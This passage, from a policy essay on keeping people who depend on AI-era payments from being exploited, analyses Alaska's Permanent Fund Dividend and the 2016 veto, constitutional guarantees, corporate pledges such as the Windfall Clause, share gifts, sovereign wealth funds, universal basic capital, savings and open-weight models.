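| Formula in statute | The official's and the agency's say over the amount | The legislature can amend the formula, or the budget can ignore it |
| Constitutional guarantee | An ordinary majority's power to change the rule and, if well drafted, to withhold the money | Amendments; taxes that take the money back; some interpretation |
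| Court enforcement | The official's and the agency's power to break the rule, if the court acts in time | Lawful changes to the rule or the budget |
| Fund at arm's length | The government's direct control over investments | Whoever decides how much the fund pays out |

In *Basic Income, Cash Transfers, and Welfare State Paternalism*, MacKay (2019) argues that supporters of unconditional payments overstate their common objection that conditions are paternalistic. By his definition, a policy is paternalistic only if it aims at the recipient's own good, lacks her consent, and rests on or expresses a low opinion of her ability to run her life. A work test that exists only to save taxpayers money doesn't aim at her good, so it isn't paternalistic. But somebody still has to decide whether she has passed, and she is just as exposed to that person whatever the test is for. Goodin's analysis therefore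 gives a reason to drop conditions even when they aren't paternalistic.

Even a universal payment needs rules about who qualifies. Alaska has paid most of its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. According to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, 666,213 people applied in 2024 and 624,489 were paid, so about one application in sixteen failed or was still pending. Applicants generally must have lived in the state for the whole qualifying year. Some convictions also disqualify people, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) describes a new process through which people whose convictions no longer stand can claim dividends for earlier years.

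Alaskans have to apply for their dividend. An automatic payment would also reach people who miss the deadline or can't manage the form, but eligibility would then depend on the state's records. Someone wrongly listed as having moved away would have to find a human to correct the error, much as Robodebt's victims did.

### Alaska's formula and the 2016 veto

The Alaska dividend comes closest to a working test of a formula set in statute. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution, which directs at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into the fund. The principal can be used only for investments that produce income. A separate public body, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, manages these investments.

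The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out the formula for the dividend:

1. The corporation adds up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and takes 21% of it.
2. It transfers half of this to a dividend account.
3. The Department of Revenue divides the money in the account by the number of eligible residents.

If the fund earned a hypothetical $5 billion a year for five years, step one would give $5.25 billion and step two $2.625 billion. With 625,000 recipients, each would get $4,200, ignoring administrative costs. Nobody has to judge whether a resident needs or deserves the money, and the five-year total smooths out bad market years.

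In May 2016 Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. The state was short of money, and in June Governor Bill Walker used his veto to reduce the sum to $695.65 million. Each recipient got $1,022, about half of what people had expected. The governor's control of the money was enough to cut the dividend, even though nobody had amended or misapplied the formula.

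Overriding the governor's veto would have taken three-fourths of the legislature, which met in July but didn't vote on an override. One person could therefore halve the payment in Alaska, as long as a little over a quarter of legislators wouldn't vote to stop him. Anna is safer partly because only a legislature could cut her pension.

### What the court could enforce

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They had to overcome a clause in Alaska's constitution that forbids the state to earmark revenue for a special purpose. The state's founders regarded earmarking as "a fiscal evil" because it took spending decisions away from elected officials, who were supposed to weigh every programme against the others each year.

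The 1976 amendment exempted the Permanent Fund from that clause. It also required the fund's income to go into the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should move automatically, with no yearly vote and no veto.

The court disagreed in August 2017. It held that the exception covered money going into the fund and didn't let the legislature earmark the income coming out. It also reasoned that legislators and voters in 1976 would surely have discussed so large a change to the budget if they had intended it, and it found almost no sign that they had. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

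This seems a fair reading of the text, but it leaves people who rely on a formula in statute without a guarantee of payment. The court also cited an earlier case in which it had let a governor veto money for longevity bonuses that a statute required the state to pay. If Anna's pension depended on a yearly budget of this kind, she could receive only half the amount set by law.

The formula had looked binding because legislatures had followed it for more than thirty years. They had also approved the transfer every year, apparently in case the constitution required it. Like Ben's ten years of regular payments, this record did not show whether future payments were guaranteed.

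Courts did protect Alaskans from unequal treatment. The legislature's first dividend plan, in 1980, tied each person's payment to how long they had lived in the state, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for violating equal protection. Together, the two cases show that a court can usually stop a government from favouring some recipients without good reason, but can't make it pay all of them generously unless the constitution requires it.

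### The dividends since

| Year | Payment per person | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last payment under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | After the veto |
| 2017 | $1,100 | |
| 2018 | $1,600 | |
| 2019 | $1,606 | |
| 2020 | $992 | |
| 2021 | $1,114 | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | |
| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes $298 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The formula would have given about $3,800 |
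| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 of energy relief |

Alaska's dividend formula is still in state law. Based on the formula payment reported in Fortune (2025), a family of four would have received about $15,200 in 2025. Such a family actually received $4,000, about 26% of that sum. According to Sabbatini, a reporter for the Juneau Independent, the 2025 dividend was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation.

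Chilkat Valley News observes that lawmakers have tended to approve larger dividends in election years since 2020. The payments averaged $2,062 in 2022, 2024 and 2026, against $1,142 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. This looks like the power that a legislature keeps over recipients as a group under a basic income. But three elections are a small sample, and oil prices were high in 2022 and, because of the war in Iran, in 2026. One-off energy relief explains much of the remaining difference. Without this relief, the 2026 dividend was the same as in 2025, and the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2024 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount and Energy Relief* (2024) gives the 2024 dividend as $1,403.83, only $92 more than in 2023.

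The cuts are a bigger problem for the hope that Clara would be protected because most residents receive the dividend too. More than 600,000 of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents get it, and lawmakers have cut it anyway. Recipients also want schools and low taxes. Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax, and the fund supplies more than 60% of its general budget (Smith, 2026, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*). In April 2026 the state House rejected a dividend of about $3,800, which would have cost nearly $2.5 billion. It voted instead for a $1,500 dividend, at a cost of $992 million, and an extra $158 million for schools. The final dividend was less than $1,500.

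This is hard to call exploitation, because the money mostly paid for services that the same Alaskans use, and few live on the dividend. Lawmakers might hesitate to make such cuts if more people did. But the same proportional cut would reduce Clara's $40,000 to about $10,500. With her $5,000 job, she would have about $15,500, just above the $15,000 floor.

### Putting the payment in the constitution

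The fund's principal has fared much better than the dividend because Alaska's constitution protects only the principal. The legislature cannot spend the principal without a constitutional amendment, and the fund now holds about $83 billion.

An amendment for the dividend would have to be worded carefully. In 2023 the Alaska House considered guaranteeing a dividend "by a formula set out in law", according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska House considers constitutional guarantee for Permanent Fund dividend*. This wording would have guaranteed a dividend but let the legislature choose the formula, even one that paid each person only a dollar.

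Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a much stronger guarantee in January 2026. The Alaska Division of Elections' *Fiscal Note* (2026) explains that his amendment would limit yearly withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. Half of that amount would go to residents as dividends "without legislative approval". For a fund worth $83 billion, 5% is $4.15 billion, and half of that would give 625,000 people about $3,300 each. A governor could no longer cut the dividend as Walker did, because there would be no appropriation to veto.

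A constitutional guarantee of the dividend would still leave the government free to take money back through taxes, because the size of a payment is easier to guarantee than what is left after tax. The Alaska Office of the Governor's *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation* (2026) pairs the dividend with a temporary sales tax that would raise $730 million a year. That is nearly $1,200 per recipient if residents paid all of it, though the plan is aimed at visitors.

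The Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23* (2026), the Senate version of the amendment, has no recorded progress since its referral to the Finance Committee in January. According to Keithley's *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* (2026), Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins intends to seek his own amendment. Keithley, who campaigns for the dividend, worries that this amendment might protect the fund but not the dividend's recipients.

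Alaska keeps the spendable earnings of its Permanent Fund in a separate account, while Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming each run their funds as a single account. Commonwealth North, an Alaskan policy forum, says that this separation allows the yearly fight over the money, and that a proposal to merge the accounts once came within one vote of reaching the ballot. Merging them and limiting withdrawals would stop the legislature from draining the fund, but wouldn't determine how much of each withdrawal went to residents.

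Making a fund independent also leaves someone with discretion over the money. An independent corporation can stop a governor from investing public money in a friend's hotel, but Alaska's has no say over how its earnings are divided. A country could give its fund's board that power too, but voters might find the board harder to remove than a legislature. Trammell and Ho note that Norway uses its fund to provide public services, so someone also has to choose between paying a dividend and funding a better hospital.

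### Can an AI company bind itself?

A company that promises to support the public starts with all four kinds of discretion: it writes the rule, interprets it, decides who qualifies and owns the money. The question is whether it can give up any of that discretion.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, was an attempt to make it do so. AI firms would commit themselves in advance, by contract, to give away part of any profits that were enormous by the standard of the whole world economy. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a firm has promised 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of that. In a year when it earned $2 trillion, it would owe $200 billion, or $25 for each of eight billion people. (The figures are invented.)

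The timing is clever because signing costs a firm very little while it is unlikely to become that rich and nobody yet knows which firm will. But if the promise came due, the firm would gain $200 billion a year by escaping it, and might have considerable influence over the government whose courts were supposed to enforce it.

OpenAI had already made a similar promise. In 2019, when it was a nonprofit, it set up a company to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to benefit humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if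 the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. It still appoints the company's board.

The nonprofit got something in return for giving up the cap, and in many futures it may be better off. Suppose the caps had added up to $2 trillion. If the company ended up worth $1 trillion, the investors could have taken all of it under the old arrangement, whereas the nonprofit would now have 26%, or $260 billion. At $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $8 trillion under the caps and would now have $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the extra right brings. These totals are again invented, and the real caps varied. The change therefore costs the nonprofit most in the futures where AI produces extreme wealth, which are also the ones in which people like Clara would need the money.

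The cap was part of OpenAI's legal structure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change that removed it before it went ahead. But only OpenAI, its investors and, in effect, those two officials had a say in the removal. The people the cap was meant to benefit had no vote and no right to sue.

A company can bind itself only by giving someone else the right to enforce its promise, and that party must have no reason to release the company from it. Investors are a poor choice because they gain when a cap is removed. A trust that named every resident as a beneficiary, with a right to go to court, would be much harder to undo. It would not help, however, if the company went bankrupt or a different company made all the money. A tax covers any company that earns the profits, whether or not it promised anything.

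### The cost of rigidity

Walker said that cutting the dividend was his hardest decision as governor, but that it was necessary to ensure future dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017). A constitutional dividend would have taken that decision away from him. A columnist in the Juneau Independent welcomed the part of Dunleavy's amendment that would protect the fund but opposed the part that would remove the dividend from the legislature's control.

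Suppose a state collects $10 billion a year, owes $6 billion of it in guaranteed payments and spends the other $4 billion on schools, hospitals and police. If revenue falls by 30% and the state can't cut the guaranteed payments, borrow or raise taxes, only $1 billion is left for services, a cut of 75%. Sharing the loss evenly would cut both payments and services by 30%. Most recipients would probably prefer that, since they also need the hospitals.

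But a guarantee can adjust without giving anyone discretion. Dunleavy's amendment would base each year's withdrawal on the fund's value in the first five of the preceding six years. If the fund lost 30% of its value and did not recover, the dividend would be unaffected in the first year and then fall by about 6 percentage points a year for five years, giving households and the state time to prepare.

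This kind of cut would hurt people without making them exploitable, because Alaskans could not protect their dividends from a fall in share prices by doing what the governor wanted. So a guarantee should mainly prevent cuts that somebody can threaten to make, and can allow cuts that follow from a published rule and affect everyone equally.

No formula can account for every crisis. Payments tied to the value of a fund won't rise just because an earthquake has left people needing more, and inflation erodes a fixed sum. If prices rose enough, the state could pay Clara every dollar the constitution promised and she still couldn't afford heating.

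An emergency clause would help, but somebody has to declare the emergency. Requiring a large majority to do so makes the clause harder to abuse, but it also lets a minority block a sensible response. Alaska already requires a three-quarters vote of lawmakers to draw on its state savings. This protects the savings, but it was also an obstacle to the $3,800 dividend in 2026, which depended on such a draw.

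A better compromise might be to entrench a minimum payment and leave the rest to the ordinary budget. If $15,000 of Clara's payment were protected from cuts, lawmakers could still use the other $25,000 to deal with a crisis. They could also threaten to cut that $25,000, but she could refuse their demands without losing her home. The minimum would have to rise with the cost of living, and any emergency cut below it could expire after a few months unless a new vote renewed it.

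## Ownership, savings and more than one provider

Even with a protected minimum, Clara lives on money that somebody else sends her. If the government ignored the constitution and stopped paying, she could vote, protest or wait for a court. Several proposals would give her something else to rely on, such as shares, savings or a second provider.

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces their income. The table lists them from least to most control.

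| Design | Where Clara's income comes from | What she could do if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The owners of AI give what they choose | Ask them to start again |
| Universal basic income | The government taxes the firms and pays everyone | Vote against the government or sue it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government owns shares and pays out the returns | Vote or sue; the government can also press the firms as a shareholder |
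| Universal basic capital | She owns shares and receives the dividends herself | Sell some shares, or join other shareholders in replacing the board |
| Capital with a shutdown device | She owns particular machines or buildings | Switch them off, or put them to other work |

The order is only approximate, because control can take different forms. Trammell and Ho note that citizens might have more say over a firm if their democratic government voted a large block of its shares than if millions of people each held a few of those same shares.

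### Gifts of shares

Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new philanthropic fund, if its stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value grows above a baseline. Like the Windfall Clause, this plan would give away more as the company got richer, but the board would decide whether to make the additions.

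Anthropic wholly owns the fund and says only that it "might explore" paying particular groups of people directly. Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin reported in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (2026) that the company did not say whether Americans would receive any of the shares. Brady (2026), in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*, points out that the fund isn't a charity, so Anthropic's leaders can use the money as they see fit. At the $2 trillion valuation she gives for the company's planned stock market listing, a 5% stake would be worth $100 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $290 to each of roughly 340 million Americans.

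The day after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk promised every American under 18 one share in his company SpaceX, then worth $147.96. Once a child owns the share, Musk can't take it back, so his discretion over it ends. But one share would cover less than four days of Clara's floor of $15,000 a year.

SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had already pledged shares to more than two million children. Brady reports that Shotwell plans to favour families near her home in central Texas, where the company has faced lawsuits and protests. A family there that hoped for a second gift might hesitate to join a lawsuit, just as Ben hesitates to refuse his patron a weekend's work.

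### The state as a shareholder

A state would be less vulnerable to firms moving their profits abroad if it drew income from a sovereign wealth fund rather than a tax. Trammell and Ho explain that a state owning shares in a firm receives dividends wherever the firm goes, and can influence the firm as an owner as well as through legislation.

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a fund that would own half of America's AI companies, as Hale reported in *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* (2026). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) puts the fund's size at $7 trillion. The idea also has support in Britain, where the MP Liam Byrne wants a National AI Dividend Fund (*A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne, 2026).

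Even $7 trillion would not support a whole population for long. If the companies paid out 3% of their value each year, the fund would receive $210 billion a year, or about $620 per American. The companies might pay nothing for years while they built data centres. A fund with half the votes might be able to insist on a dividend, but the companies would then have less to invest.

Owning the firms would also change the government's incentives. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan would give the government major control over the companies and a reason to make sure they never fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want the state as an investor partly to protect themselves from regulation.

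The worry that a government will protect firms it partly owns is reasonable. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the value of the four firms by $200 billion. A government that owned half their shares would lose $100 billion by passing it. If the fund also paid everyone's income, voters might oppose the rule for the same reason. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of government stakes overlook their "civic dividends". But a stake would make the firms harder to control if it led the state to protect them from its own laws.

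Even with a fund, Clara would still rely on one payment from one government. That government could cut the payment even as the fund grew, as Alaska's lawmakers have done with the state's dividend. The fund mainly strengthens the government against the firms, which helps Clara as long as the government acts in her interest.

### Shares of her own

Under universal basic capital, the shares would belong to Clara. Suppose she receives $400,000 worth of shares in a wide range of companies, and they pay 4% a year, or $16,000. The government reduces her payment to $24,000, so her total income is still $40,000.

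If the government then stopped paying, she would have a total of $21,000 from her dividends and the $5,000 job, which is $19,000 less than before. Because her income would stay above her $15,000 floor, her weighted loss would also be $19,000, compared with $55,000 without the shares. If she thought refusing a demand carried a 50% risk of losing the payment, the largest demand she would accept would fall from $27,500 to $9,500.

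Giving 250 million adults this protection, at $400,000 each, would take $100 trillion worth of shares, about fourteen times the size of the fund Sanders proposed. Smaller grants would still help, particularly if they covered the part of her income below the floor.

#### Selling the shares

Clara could also sell some of her shares in an emergency, but she would have less income afterwards. If 5% of the remaining shareholders sold everything each year, only 36% would still own shares after twenty years. The first to sell would probably be those with debts or sick relatives, and they might have to accept a low price because they needed the money quickly. Most of the buyers would already be rich.

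Trammell and Ho mention that the government might restrict sales, and might also stop people from borrowing against a future basic income. American children's investment accounts already restrict some sales. Since September 2026, donors have been able to give shares that the recipient must hold for at least five years. The drawback, Brady points out, is that millions of small shareholders can't sell if the company gets into trouble.

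A permanent ban on selling shares would keep ownership widely spread, but Clara could not sell hers to get through a dispute with the government. If officials could grant exceptions for hardship, she would have to persuade one that her hardship was serious enough. It might work better to let her sell a limited amount each year, at the market price, to a public fund that passed the shares on to people who had just turned eighteen.

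#### Controlling the company

Small shareholders rarely control a company. Goswami (2026) estimates in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* that Musk's gift is about 1% of his SpaceX holdings. If every share carried one vote and all the children voted together, Musk would still have about 99 votes for every one of theirs. Companies can also issue shares without votes or give the founders' shares extra votes.

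Clara does not need control of a company if she only wants another source of income. But a company's board decides how much to pay in dividends, so if she owned shares in only one company, she would depend on its board. Owning shares in hundreds of companies avoids this problem, unless four of them earn nearly all the profits.

Shareholders who wanted influence would have to organise. Trammell and Ho suggest that a sovereign wealth fund could vote more cheaply on everyone's behalf, and that new kinds of company might let minority shareholders veto certain changes. A veto seems more useful to people like Clara than an ordinary vote, because they don't need to run an AI company but may badly need to stop it from moving its assets into a new company in which they own nothing.

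#### Taxes and seizure

A government that can stop a payment can also tax dividends at 90%, or pass a law to take the shares. Ownership still has an advantage, because rich shareholders rely on the same property law as Clara and would fight a law that let the government take anyone's shares. They would be her allies, as some workers are for pensioners.

She would lose those allies if her shares were legally different from everyone else's. A government could tax or freeze special "citizen accounts" without touching the investments of the rich. Ordinary shares in ordinary accounts would therefore be safer, though also easier to sell.

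### Machines that their owners can switch off

Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme form of control in which each citizen owns valuable equipment and can quickly redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks. They use it to show what it would mean for people to control capital directly, without going through a government, a board or a court.

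The device would give people back something like the ability to strike. In the earlier calculation, a strike by a tenth of today's workers reduced the country's output by about 6%. If citizens owned a fifth of all the machines and switched them off, output might fall by 20%. The effect would be smaller if other machines were idle, and it would not last long if AI could build replacements within weeks. The owners would lose income too, so they would need savings, as strikers do.

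Clara would have little leverage on her own. If the government stopped only her payment, she would achieve nothing by switching off her machine, one among millions, unless other owners switched theirs off too.

A few owners would have far too much power. If one man's machine pumped a town's water, all four of Goodin's conditions would hold, and a measure meant to protect one dependent would have put the whole town in Ben's position.

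Other people could also gain control of the switches. Criminals might break into the devices, the manufacturer might keep a way to override them, and a government might force owners to hand over their codes. With a fifth of the economy connected to one kind of device, a single fault could also do more damage than any strike.

The law could avoid some of these dangers by exempting hospitals, power and water from shutdowns, and by requiring several days' notice and the agreement of, say, 100,000 owners before a shutdown could begin. This would stop the man with the pump from extorting the town. It would still allow a protest against a government that had stopped everyone's payments, which is when people without valuable labour most need some leverage.

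### What savings can buy

Savings are a much simpler form of protection. Suppose Clara's neighbour Daniel needs $2,000 a month and has $12,000 in the bank. If his provider stopped paying because he had refused a demand, he could live as before for six months. This is at least twice what George McNeill thought a worker needed to bargain freely.

In six months Daniel might find work, move to a cheaper town or win an appeal. If a tribunal took four months to restore his payments, he would still have $4,000 when they resumed. If it took three years, he would need $72,000 to cover the wait. So savings and fast appeals are worth more together than separately.

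A provider that knew Daniel's bank balance could wait until his savings ran out. He would then have to rebuild them before he could refuse another demand, and at $200 a month, saving $12,000 takes five years. Savings therefore suit a worker with an occasional bad employer better than someone whose only provider makes demands every year.

Public policy can help or hinder saving. If a benefit excludes anyone with more than $5,000, Daniel has to spend most of his reserve before he can claim it, and he then depends entirely on the office that pays him. A universal payment avoids this problem because his bank balance doesn't affect it.

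Where he keeps the money also matters. If he had bought shares and the market fell by 30%, his $12,000 would shrink to $8,400, enough for just over four months. Money in a bank is steadier, but a government could freeze the account, so savings that protect him well against an employer or an AI firm may be of little use against the state.

### More than one source of AI

Clara also relies on AI firms as a customer. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which people can use only through the company that runs them. Four providers are enough to give her a choice, if they are really independent.

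Open-weight models give her another option. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer can refuse to publish its next model, but it can't take back copies that other people already have. If several companies run the same open model, they can compete on price without all depending on its developer, the way five bakeries might all depend on one mill.

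#### How far open models are behind

Whether an open model is a good alternative depends partly on how far it trails the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) measures this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the first date on which a public closed model reached the open model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

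Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months in cybersecurity. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

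A gap of three to ten months is tolerable for most of what Clara does. A model from last spring can explain a debt notice well. The gap matters more if criminals, or a government or company she is in a dispute with, use the newest model against her.

#### Who owns the computers

Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, more than ninety times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Clara would probably have to rent computing power, though she could choose among the companies that offer it.

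Smaller models avoid this problem for some tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Someone like Grace could keep using such a model even if every foreign AI company left her country.

Governments can also supply computing power. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. By contrast, none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined included the full data recipe, so outsiders could use those models but not easily rebuild them. Public computers would give Clara another source of AI, but somebody would have to decide who could use them and for what. She would be safer if the law gave each resident a fixed amount of computing time than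 if she had to apply for it.

#### Why a model can't pay the rent

A free AI model would not end Clara's dependence on the government's payment. It could teach her children and design her a greenhouse, but she would still need land, glass and electricity to build it, and she would still have to pay rent.

Clara couldn't earn much by selling what the model produces, because everyone else would have the same model. If a year's bookkeeping for a small shop cost $5 in computing power, she couldn't charge $500 for it, because the shopkeeper could run the model himself. An accountant who used AI in 2026 could also sell her own judgment, but by assumption Clara's is no longer worth much.

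Open models could even make her payment harder to fund. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax that relies on companies that bill for AI, and they list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem. Each person who switches to a self-hosted copy depends less on the AI firms but may also reduce the tax revenue that everybody lives on.

### Cash or services

A government could give Clara her flat, food and health care directly. Trammell and Ho call this universal basic services. Goodin preferred such services to cash because he thought they protected people better against exploitation.

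Panitch and Horne trace this preference to the common view that needs are more urgent than other wants. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagined a man willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man has a stronger claim to help with food than with the monument. But Panitch and Horne point out that this doesn't settle whether to give him groceries or money to buy them. Each good provided in kind meets only one need, whereas a family can spend cash on whatever it needs most that month. If Clara is healthy but her boiler breaks, even a generous health service won't help her pay for the repair.

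Providing services instead of cash protects people from price rises, which could become important if AI made land and energy scarce. If rents triple, someone with a right to a flat still has a flat, but a fixed payment may cover only a third of the rent. However, Clara can take cash to another landlord. A reasonable policy might provide services where prices are unstable or suppliers are much alike, and cash for everything else.

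Some supporters of basic income think that goods in kind are also insulting, because they imply that poor people can't manage money. MacKay replies that a government may have better reasons for providing them. It may owe its citizens decent housing as such, or services may cost less than cash for the same result, or local markets may work badly.

MacKay's analysis also applies to giving people shares instead of money. Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons for doing so:

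- People might save too little of a basic income, or invest it badly.
- A few very rich owners might use their capital to dominate everyone else.
- The state might be able to buy and manage the shares more cheaply.

On MacKay's definition, only the first reason would make the policy paternalistic. Identical bans on selling shares could therefore be paternalistic in one country but not in another.

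MacKay thinks treating competent adults paternalistically is always wrong to some degree but can still be justified overall. The wrong is greater when a policy overrides people's goals than when it only corrects how they pursue them, so it would be worse to stop a man from selling shares to pay for a pilgrimage than to make him spread his retirement savings over several companies. It is also worse to single out a group, so a ban on selling that applied only to poor shareholders would be more insulting than one that applied to everyone. MacKay adds that a policy isn't paternalistic towards people who have authorised it, for example by voting for it in a referendum.

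These are good reasons to be careful about restrictions, but they don't show which form of support leaves people less exposed. Even a restriction that insults nobody can prevent Clara from raising money when she most needs it, and officials may be unable to take away a service that was set up for condescending reasons.

### The designs side by side

The table compares each design, on its own, with living entirely on voluntary payments from one AI firm. For designs that supply AI services, the baseline is relying on one firm for those services. "Need" refers to the kind of resource, so the need remains even when somebody is meeting it.

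| Design | Need | No other source | Discretion | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Company trust that residents can enforce in court | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Basic income under an ordinary law | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced; lawmakers can change it | Reduced while votes count |
| Minimum payment in the constitution | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced further; amendment and slow courts remain | Reduced while votes count |
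| Fast appeals and independent audits | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced | Unchanged |
| Token tax in a country like Grace's | Unchanged | Reduced slightly | Reduced for that revenue | Reduced slightly |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reduced; the government sets the payout | Reduced while votes count |
| Universal basic capital | Unchanged | Reduced; removed if dividends cover basic living | Reduced; boards and tax law remain | Reduced |
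| Capital with a shutdown device | Unchanged | Reduced, as with other capital | Reduced | Reduced most, if owners act together |
| Savings | Unchanged | Reduced until they run out | Unchanged | Reduced until they run out |
| Competing AI suppliers | Unchanged | Removed for AI services, if they are independent | Unchanged | Reduced for AI services |
| Open-weight models | Unchanged | Reduced for AI services | Removed for copies people already have | Reduced for AI services |
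| Public computing capacity | Unchanged | Reduced for AI services | Reduced if the law fixes each person's share | Reduced for AI services |
| Services in kind | Reduced for cash | Unchanged | Reduced if people have a legal right to them | Reduced for cash |
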